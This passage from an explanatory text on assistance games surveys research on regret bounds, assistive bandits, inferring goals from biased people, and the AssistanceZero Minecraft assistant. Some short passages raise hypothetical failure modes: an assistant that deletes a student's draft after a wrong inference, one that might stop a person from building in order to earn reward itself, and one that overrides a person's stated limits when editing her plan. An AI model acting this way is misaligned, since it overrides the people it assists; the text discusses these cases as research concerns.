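In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for learning in repeated assistance games. Each of the $T$ rounds is a single exchange, like the sexton's, and the person's goal can change between rounds. The assistant sees the reward, a number between 0 and 1, as if the person honestly rated every response.

They measure success by *assistance regret*:

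$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H^*,\, \pi_A^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^*, \pi_A^*; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t, \pi_A^t; \theta_t).$$

The first sum is the total reward the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have received. The second is the total reward the person and the assistant actually received. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The new algorithms achieve this for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, so the average reward eventually reaches at least about 63 per cent of the best pair's. In the example of the sexton's lanterns, a perfect code gets 1 per round and guessing gets 0.33, so the guaranteed long-run average is 0.63 per round.

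### Too many policies to search

With $N$ goals, $M_H$ actions for the person and $M_A$ for the assistant, there are $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ pairs of policies. If all three numbers are ten, there are $10^{20}$ pairs.

To avoid searching them all, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as something like a menu. Each of the person's actions is a button, and the policy fixes what the assistant does when she presses it. An item $x$ is one button together with the response it brings. From any menu $S$, the person can choose the best item for her goal $\theta$, so the menu's value to her is

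$$v(S, \theta) = \max_{x \in S}\, r(x; \theta).$$

This means the algorithm only has to choose a menu. Adding an item to a longer menu never helps more than adding it to a shorter one, a property called submodularity. Efficient methods for such problems can get at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible value.

The fraction is easiest to explain when the buttons only send signals. Suppose there are $k$ buttons, and a designer fills the menu one response at a time, always adding the response that helps most. The best menu has $k$ responses, so adding at least one of them must close $1/k$ or more of the remaining gap between the current menu's value and the best menu's. After $k$ additions, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best menu's value, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37 per cent. The actual algorithm optimises a blend of menus and then selects one at random, and its loss has the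 same limit.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can improve on this fraction. Their proof uses a problem already known to be hard, which is to choose $k$ sets from a collection so that together they cover as many elements as possible. They treat each element as a goal and each set as a response, which earns 1 if the set contains the person's goal. The person has only $k$ signals, so she can elicit only $k$ of the responses.

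It is NP-hard even to distinguish collections where some $k$ sets cover everything from collections where no $k$ sets cover more than slightly over 63 per cent. An efficient learner that beat 63 per cent could be used to tell these cases apart by having it play with random goals. If one of its policy pairs scored above the threshold, some $k$ sets must cover everything. This test would never wrongly return yes, and when the correct answer was yes, it would return yes with a fixed positive probability. RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with this kind of one-sided error, so the existence of such a learner would imply that RP = NP, which most theorists believe is false.

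The proof relies on there being fewer signals than goals. If the person can describe every goal in words without penalty, she can give each one its own signal, and finding a good pair of policies is no longer hard for this reason.

### Learning without a common plan

Even with an efficient way to choose policies, nobody can hand both players the same plan. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues imagine a planner that chooses a pair $(\bar\pi_H^t, \bar\pi_A^t)$ in each round. The person runs the planner herself and plays her half. The assistant can't see the plan, so it learns a policy $\pi_A^t$ from her actions and the rewards. Adding and subtracting the planner's reward splits the regret in two:

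$$R_T^\alpha = \underbrace{\alpha \max \sum_t r_t(\pi_H^*, \pi_A^*) - \sum_t r_t(\bar\pi_H^t, \bar\pi_A^t)}_{\text{the planner's regret}} + \underbrace{\sum_t r_t(\bar\pi_H^t, \bar\pi_A^t) - \sum_t r_t(\bar\pi_H^t, \pi_A^t)}_{\text{the assistant's lag}}.$$

While the person's plan stays the same, the assistant faces a fixed code and can learn it. When the plan changes, the assistant has to learn again. If the plan changes $p$ times over $T$ rounds, standard learning methods keep the lag to about $\sqrt{Tp}$. The person should therefore change her plan rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly.

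Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed a planner that has regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ and changes its plan about $\sqrt{T}$ times. The lag is then about $\sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}$, which dominates the total.

The total falls to about $\sqrt{T}$ if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. When the plan changes, the person plays a secret random string of actions to announce the change, then spells out the assistant's new policy. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, an announcement takes $8 + 10 = 18$ rounds, during which the person acts without regard to what she currently wants. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ except by logarithmic factors. It is not known whether players can reach $\sqrt{T}$ without agreeing on a code in advance.

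These bounds are informative only for very long games. If each player has ten actions, the first bound is about $100\,T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms and constant factors. It guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 per round only after about a trillion rounds. With the shared code, the same guarantee takes about four million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so learning could be much faster than these bounds guarantee.

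### What the guarantee asks of the person

The person's part of the algorithm is unrealistic. She has to remember every past goal, optimise a blend of menus, and convert the result into a policy with random numbers drawn before the first round. She must also ignore how the assistant responds, because the planner uses only her past goals and its own random numbers. If the assistant misreads her, she is supposed to send the same signal again. People in Overcooked often changed direction instead when an agent kept running into them.

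Part of the guarantee still holds if she has a fixed habit, because the bound on the assistant's lag doesn't require her policy to come from the planner. If she keeps to any one code, the assistant will eventually do about as well as if it had known that code from the start. This would solve the problem of the reversed lantern code, because the assistant could detect the mistake from the rewards. In a simple case with ten signals, ten responses and one right response to each signal, the assistant could try responses until one worked. It would fail at most nine times per signal, or 90 times in all.

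Even if the sexton's partner learns her code perfectly, the pair will do badly if the code is poor. If she hangs lanterns at random, they still succeed only one time in three. The 63 per cent guarantee no longer holds, because it depended on the person choosing her policies well.

If she changes her code often, even the bound on the lag becomes useless, since $\sqrt{Tp}$ approaches $T$ as $p$ approaches $T$. The guarantee also assumes that her goals don't depend on earlier play, although someone may want a different song because of what the assistant has just played. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can happen when goals react to play in the least helpful way. With ten goals and nine signals, the best fixed pair would earn at least 0.9 per round, so 63 per cent of its earnings would be at least 0.57, but such goals can hold the learners to 0.5 however long they play.

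The hardest case is a person who is also learning. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) discusses a partner who responds to whatever the other player has done most often. If an assistant has said heads 100 times and then switches to tails, the partner will keep saying heads for about another 100 rounds. The assistant may stop trying tails long before she switches.

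Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning algorithm can match the best fixed choice with every adaptive partner, even if early mistakes never do lasting harm. An assistant that eventually settles on one option may do so before a better one has had time to pay off. If it never settles, it could have a partner who always takes slightly longer to respond than the assistant is willing to wait. With ten options and a maximum reward of 1, the average loss can be at least about 0.32 per round.

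The partner in the proof is designed to defeat a particular algorithm, but an ordinary user has no reason to behave that way. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore propose assuming that partners adapt only in ways that make sense given their beliefs about the other player, perhaps with a limited number of reasoning steps. An assistant would then need to model how its user learns as well as the code she uses now.

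## Helping people whose biases are unknown

Someone rearranging her desk may try several layouts before she knows which one she likes. The standard assistance game assumes that she knows her goal from the start, so a robot watching her treats each layout she tries as evidence of what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a version of the game in which the person is still learning her preferences.

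### Still finding out what she likes

Their model builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several levers, or arms, with unknown average payoffs. In each round, the person asks for an arm. The robot sees her request and pulls either that arm or another one. She then sees which arm it pulled and what it paid, but the robot never sees the payoff. The aim is to minimise regret, the total they lose by not always pulling the best arm:

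$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average payoff and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm the robot pulls in round $t$.

If she already knows the best arm and only occasionally asks for the wrong one, the robot can easily help her by pulling whichever arm she has requested most often. Suppose there are two arms and she asks for the better one 90 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues prove a bound that in this case limits the robot to $1/(\sqrt{0.9}-\sqrt{0.1})^2 = 2.5$ wrong pulls on average, however long the game lasts.

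The same robot can fail permanently with someone who is learning. For example, it might order her lunch. She knows that her usual café is good half the time, but not that a new café is good 80 per cent of the time. She asks for the new café on the first day, and after that for whichever has the better record. The robot orders from the café she has requested most often, and follows her latest request if there is a tie.

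The first lunch from the new café is bad one time in five. When it is, she asks for her usual café, the robot agrees, and she never gets evidence that would change her mind. They lose 0.3 good lunches a day forever. The robot treats every further request as new evidence that she prefers the usual café, even though all of these requests result from the same bad lunch.

A robot that knows she is learning can prevent this by sometimes ordering from each café regardless of what she asks for, but less and less often over time. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then goes to zero, as long as she requests the arm with the best record more often than any other. They also trained robots for a variant in which the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets her pull one. These robots first tried arms at random to give her experience, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled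 the arm she seemed to favour.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

A person who does worse alone can be easier to help. Suppose each pull pays either 1 or 0, and a person follows "win-stay, lose-shift". She asks for the same arm again if the last pull paid, and for a different one at random if it didn't. On her own, she never settles on one arm. If two arms pay 80 and 50 per cent of the time, she spends two sevenths of her time on the worse one and loses about 0.09 per round on average compared with always pulling the better one.

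With help from a robot that knows her rule, she can do as well as the best possible learner. Because she asks for the same arm after a reward and a different arm otherwise, the robot can infer every payoff from her requests. It can then follow an optimal strategy instead of pulling the arms she asks for.

Chan and colleagues tested this in simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. A win-stay, lose-shift person with a robot had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without a robot. The researchers attribute the small difference to imperfect training of the robot. Across 12 simulated ways of choosing, people whose first five requests revealed more about the best arm tended to have lower regret with a robot's help (correlation −0.82).

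This advantage depends on the robot being free to override her. When she and the robot took turns pulling arms, win-stay, lose-shift became less attractive because the arms she chose on her turns were always pulled.

The robot also has to know which rule the person follows. Someone who asks for a different option after a good result and the same one after a bad result reveals as much about the payoffs as someone who follows win-stay, lose-shift. But a robot that expects win-stay, lose-shift will mistake this person's good results for bad ones and vice versa, as with the reversed lantern code.

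### The cost of a wrong model of a learner

Chan and colleagues paired each trained robot with every kind of simulated person to see how much a wrong model matters. The table shows some of the results as changes in total payoff compared with having no robot. Always pulling the best arm would earn 40 on average.

| How the person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes a mostly greedy learner | Robot that assumes she knows the best arm |
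|---|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10 per cent random choices ("mostly greedy") | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| A rule from psychology that favours uncertain arms | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person already knew what she liked, it did harm in four cases out of five. When it assumed that she was a mostly greedy learner, it helped every learner who had much room for improvement, even if that assumption was wrong. But a wrong model of learning can also do harm. A robot that expected the person to follow a win-stay, lose-shift strategy lowered the mostly greedy learner's payoff by 0.60.

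Assuming a noisily optimal person also made the robot's inferences worse. For three of the five kinds of learner, the robot gave the true payoffs less probability after five requests than it had at the start. All these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call the lack of realistic human strategies a major limitation.

### Tea, coffee and the limits of observation

Each of these robots started from an assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot without such an assumption can't learn both what someone wants and how she chooses by watching her, no matter how long it watches.

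They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. All her biases are in the planner. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

Suppose a woman can have tea or coffee in the morning and always has tea. At least three pairs fit.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses | What she drinks | What a robot should bring |
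|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Tea | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option | Tea | Coffee |
| 0 | 0 | Has tea out of habit | Tea | Either |

All three pairs predict tea with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged no matter how many mornings the robot observes. If the robot starts by giving each pair a probability of one third, bringing tea is worth $(1 - 1 + 0)/3 = 0$ on average, the same as bringing coffee.

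Watching her in more situations doesn't help identify her reward function, because any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. For example, her planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against her preferences would give the wrong answer.

If the robot can't rule out any reward function, then for any strategy it follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. In the two-drink case, the robot can do no better than toss a coin, which gives the person the wrong drink half the time, whichever she prefers.

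### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that this can't tell a reward function from its opposite. Define the reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

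so the reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour, and writing it down takes only two extra minus signs.

Simplicity also favours explanations that are useless to an assistant. Any pair that fits her behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs "she has no preferences and simply does this" and "she wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds" add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available.

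Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is much longer. It would have to record, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less influence on what she will pay for wine. They can't prove this, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account. But the proof about the reversed pair still shows that simplicity alone isn't enough to work out what someone wants.

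### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. In the tea example, it is enough to assume that people usually choose what they like. With this assumption, the robot can treat the thousand mornings on which she drank tea as evidence of what she likes. If it gives the first pair a probability of 98 per cent and the other two 1 per cent each, bringing tea is worth 0.97 on average.

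Another way is to observe some tasks where the goal is already known. If we know she was trying to win a prize and she took the sensible steps to win it, we can rule out the reversed planner, provided she plans the same way elsewhere.

A third way is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and can call or fold. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely hand. These goals are opposites, but calling is reasonable in both cases. If we could see that she worked out the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. With a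 real brain, we would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

The poker example is more worrying in practice than the example of the woman who always picks the worse drink, because few designers would take the drink example seriously. Designers will more often face two plausible explanations that call for different kinds of help.

### Learning biases from data

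*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. An assistant that assumes she overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

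They tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead of choosing a bias in advance. They modelled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents that planned routes through grids with seven good or bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the agents also had random noise in their choices.

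Shah and colleagues compared two ways of breaking the tie. The first method learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The second was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table shows how much of the available reward an agent would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over all the demonstrators. The last column shows how well each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps.

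| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67% | 61% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 3% | 72% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without the starting assumption, the method found the best predictor of behaviour but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. This shows much more clearly than the nine observations in Milli and Dragan's example that a method can predict actions well and still infer goals badly.

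Shah and colleagues were not optimistic about their two successful methods, because the neural network was a poor planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the reward from under 90 per cent to 98 per cent. They conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is small by comparison. That seems too harsh, at least for these demonstrators. The exact planner earned only 9 per cent when the optimal demonstrator's choices became noisy, and it averaged 72 per cent over all 12 demonstrators, a lower average than either learning method achieved. An exact planner is therefore excellent if the designer has guessed the person's behaviour correctly, which is rarely the case with real people.

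Both methods also assume that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, but a real student may be overconfident about papers and cautious about money.

### Habits instead of independent mistakes

A designer can also allow for biases without listing them, by assuming that people repeat their mistakes. The Boltzmann-rational model instead treats each choice as independent once the goal is known, so an assistant that knows the goal can't use past mistakes to predict future ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who has walked to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. The Boltzmann-rational model still predicts that she will take route B on the fifth day.

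Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies. A person draws a policy once, with probability

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, and then keeps to it. Better policies are likelier, but someone who has drawn a slightly worse one will go on making the same mistakes. After watching her for a while, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to work out which policies she might be following.

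Suppose there are only two routes, and 27 per cent of people habitually take the longer one. Everyone departs from their habit one day in ten. If a person takes the longer route four days in a row, the odds that it is her habit are $0.27 \times 0.9^4$ to $0.73 \times 0.1^4$, or over 2,000 to 1. The assistant should therefore expect her to take it again with about 90 per cent probability. A model that treats each day's mistake as independent would still give a probability of about 27 per cent.

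The difference matters even more if the assistant doesn't know her goal. Perhaps she prefers to walk past the park on route A, even if another route is shorter. An assistant that treats each day's choice as independent will become more confident of this every morning she takes route A, even if she is only repeating a habit. The assistant in the first section made the same error when it counted six identical signals from one person as six pieces of evidence.

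There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. It takes a situation and a list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. They rewarded the network for producing policies that score well and differ from one another. They then trained a second network on 50,000 generated players to predict a player's next move from their earlier ones. All of this required only the rules and the reward, with no human data.

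Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked. In all three kitchens, the new model predicted people's moves nearly as well as a model cloned from other human games, while the Boltzmann-rational model did no better than guessing. However, people stood still in most time steps. A model built from random policies, with no knowledge of the reward, also seemed to do well because it learned to predict standing still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those steps, the random policies did badly and the Boltzmann-rational model did better than before, but the new model and the clone still predicted better than both.

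They also trained assistants with the generated players as partners. These assistants did better when paired with a cloned human than assistants trained with Boltzmann-rational partners. Surprisingly, letting an assistant remember its partner's earlier moves made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that assistants with memory are just harder to train. But because assistants without memory did about as well, adapting to a partner's habits can't explain the improvement. It may have come from training with varied partners, as in fictitious co-play.

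In all these tests the assistant knew the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about rewards, but they leave this to future work. The results of Shah and colleagues are a reason to test that expectation, although a model that prefers high-scoring policies does at least include an assumption for choosing between explanations that fit a person's behavior equally well.

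### Giving advice while inferring the bias

An assistant that only gives advice can learn about a bias from the suggestions that someone turns down. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that estimates a person's goal and her bias at the same time. In their model of her, she first thinks of an action $a$ herself, then compares it with the suggestion $a'$ and switches with probability

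$$p(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[Q(a') - Q(a)]\big)},$$

where $Q$ is the value she sees in each action. Her bias can distort $Q$ or rule out some actions completely.

One of their tasks is to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 places. About half the simulated people refuse to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route, because they resist large changes to a plan. If one of them turns down a distant museum, the assistant has to work out whether she dislikes museums or only the detour.

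Suppose an assistant starts with a 50 per cent belief that a person likes museums and, independently, a 50 per cent belief that she has the bias. Without the bias, she accepts a museum 90 per cent of the time if she likes museums and 10 per cent of the time if she doesn't. When she turns down the distant museum, an assistant that ignores the bias lowers its belief that she likes museums to 10 per cent, while one that allows for the bias lowers it only to 37 per cent. If she then accepts a suggested museum round the corner, the second assistant's belief rises to 84 per cent, while the first's only returns to 50.

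De Peuter and Kaski simulated 75 such trips. They compared their assistant, which gave advice, with several that learned what the person wanted and then made the plan for her. From 18 interactions onwards, people who received advice had better plans than people who used any of the other assistants. After more than 11 interactions, the advising assistant also did better than versions of it that assumed everyone or no one had the bias.

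The second task was managing the stock of three products, with people who consistently overestimated or underestimated demand. The table shows the average score over 20 runs.

| Kind of help | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Takes over, but can hand a decision back to her | 163.1 |
| Watches her, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Gives advice or acts directly | 175.0 |
| Gives advice | 185.5 |
| Takes over, knowing her true goal | 187.6 |

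The assistants that acted in the person's place also inferred biases, so inferring biases doesn't explain why advice worked better. De Peuter and Kaski attribute most of the advantage to the person's ability to ignore bad advice. When an assistant acts directly on a wrong inference, nobody corrects the mistake.

These results come from people whose behavior fit the assistant's model exactly. The assistant had to estimate how strong a bias was, or whether a person had it, but its model already specified the form the bias would take. De Peuter and Kaski did not test the assistant with people who had a bias outside the model.

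They also had to decide that the 500-metre rule was a bias. Someone with a bad knee might follow the same rule for a good reason and make the same choices. In the day-trip task, the version of the assistant that could edit the plan directly scored higher, partly because it could add distant places that the person would have refused. Adding those places helps the person if the rule is a bias but overrides her wishes if it is a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the assistant can't tell which it is from her choices alone.

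### From a wrong model to a wrong goal

Some mistakes in a model of a person distort the inferred goal much more than others. Hong and colleagues, whose bound links error in the model to error in the inferred goal, give a worst-case example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is narrow enough, she will almost never pick a number from it, so a model that omits this bias describes her behaviour nearly perfectly. But if the robot's only observation comes from that interval, it will infer that she likes high numbers.

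Ordinary biases produce more predictable errors. In one of Hong and colleagues' grids, a person can stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth 3, and 30 per cent of her moves go astray. If she underestimates this risk, she heads for the goal when she should stop. A robot that assumes she knows the risk will infer that the goal is worth more to her than it is. If she is short-sighted and stops at the nearby square, the robot will infer that the goal is worth less to her than it is.

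Hong and colleagues prove that the gap between her behaviour and the model's grows at most in proportion to such a bias. For short-sightedness, where she discounts the future by $\gamma^*$ and the robot assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the gap is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This is reassuring about the trend but not about the size. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500, which is far too high to rule out a serious error in the inferred reward. The evidence that errors stay small comes from the experiments.

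The only experiment with real people used recordings of ten players of a lunar landing game, from which the robot had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues cloned the players' behaviour, then gave the robot a series of models of the player, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the clone. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately the robot located the pad. This result is encouraging, but the models were made by mixing the near-optimal pilot with the clone, so each improvement moved towards the correct model. Designers who don't know the correct model may fix one error and introduce another.

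### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

A biased person can be easier to understand than a rational one, if the robot knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver who has to merge into another lane. A rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she likes to drive fast, so a robot can't learn this preference from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who doesn't care about speed stays in lane. The bias breaks the tie between the two preferences, much as the literal robot's slips broke the tie in the block game.

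Random mistakes can be informative too. Someone who never errs will always choose her favourite, whether she prefers it by 1 point or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ chooses it 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. Over 30 choices, she would pick it about 22 times in the first case and 29 in the second, so a robot can estimate how strongly she prefers it.

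To find out how common this is, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. The robot knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. After 30 steps, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the robot inferred the reward better than it did from a rational person. The exception was a model of people who perceive gains and losses unevenly. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that the biases people actually have usually help.

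The benefit disappears if the robot mistakes a systematic bias for random noise. In some of the simulations, such a robot ended up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the person's behaviour, as happened with the learners in the bandit game. But a robot that assumed the right kind of bias still did better than one that assumed noise, even if it didn't know exactly how strong the bias was.

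## Minecraft: planning against a model of people learned from data

In most of those experiments, researchers invented both the people and their biases, and the robot chose from a short list of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with far too many possible goals to list, and tested their assistant with real people. A person builds a house in Minecraft, a computer game in which players place and break cubic blocks. She follows a transparent blueprint of the finished house. The assistant works beside her but can't see the blueprint, so it has to infer the house from what she does.

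The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. On each turn, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That makes over 20,000 possible actions, although few are valid at any moment. The houses come from a collection that people built for an earlier project, and the researchers kept some back for testing. They estimate that there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

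The pair gains a point for each action that brings the building one step closer to the blueprint, and loses a point for each that takes it one step further away. If the assistant puts a block where there should be none, the pair loses a point but gets it back when either player breaks the block, so the only loss from a corrected mistake is time. The assistant can also help in some ways while knowing very little about the goal. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof.

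The assistant still has to decide when to start helping. *MindZero* (2026), which uses a smaller building task, notes that an assistant that takes too long to infer the goal has little left to do, but one that commits too early may build the wrong thing and have to start again.

### One fixed model instead of an equilibrium

Laidlaw and colleagues chose a human model, kept it fixed, and trained the assistant to be a best response to it, instead of looking for an equilibrium. This removes the problem of choosing between equally good codes, because a model learned from recordings already contains the habits of the people in them. The assistant only has to fit in with those habits, but its performance depends heavily on the model being right.

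Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even with a fixed human model. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. These rewards were very noisy because they also depended on the person's actions, and because a sensible guess about the house could still turn out wrong. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

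Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

### Predicting first, then planning

The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a tree search. AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the rules of the game and can compute who has won. An assistant can't look ahead in the same way because it isn't given the person's next action or which blocks will score.

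AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts both. From the history $h$ of the game so far, it gives a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house, and a probability for each action the person might take next. Like AlphaZero's network, it also suggests actions and estimates how many points will follow. The search then simulates possible futures:

1. It picks an assistant action that has looked promising so far or that it has rarely tried.
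2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the resulting state of the building and estimates the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, and uses the network's estimate for everything after that.
5. It updates the average value of each assistant action along the way.

The estimated reward is an average over the predicted goals:

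$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h'$ is the history after both actions. The program doesn't have to add up $10^{400}$ terms, because each action changes at most one block. Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent probability that an empty position should hold stone and a 30 per cent probability that it should stay empty. Placing stone there then earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points on average.

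The network learns from simulated games, where the training program has access to the true house and can compare it with the prediction. The table shows results on new houses, with a simulated person who imitates the recordings. "Her actions" counts only the blocks she places or breaks.

| Assistant | House completed | Her actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
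| Standard PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so by then the network had learned to choose good actions without it. But a version of AssistanceZero without memory, which was given only the current state of the building, contributed nothing useful, presumably because it couldn't combine clues from the person's earlier actions.

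### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues next had to choose which human model to train with. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In nine sessions the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight human models.

Two of the models learned to build as well as possible, without using the recordings. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational, and the other used AlphaZero. Three more were clones, made by behaviour cloning as in Overcooked, with one trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. The last three used piKL, which combines a clone with planning.

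The table gives each model's cross-entropy on the solo sessions. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the person's actual action, so lower is better. The other columns show how much of a house each model completed on its own.

| Model | Cross-entropy | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
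| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for AlphaZero and about 1 in 200,000 for PPO. Spreading probability evenly over all 20,000 or so actions would give a cross-entropy of about 10, so the PPO model, which is roughly Boltzmann-rational, predicted people worse than uniform guessing. This is probably partly because the same blocks can be laid in a huge number of equally efficient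 orders, and a model that favours one order gives almost no probability to the actions of someone following another.

The clones had the opposite problem. They predicted single actions well, but after ten minutes they had finished only about half as much as real people. Laidlaw and colleagues think small errors accumulate until a clone reaches a situation its recordings don't cover, as with the clones in Hanabi.

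Because there were so few recordings, the researchers also randomly swapped block types throughout a scene during training, so that a stone wall might become a wooden one. This is similar to how other-play relabels colours in Hanabi. Without the swapping, the best clone's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.41.

### How piKL combines habits with planning

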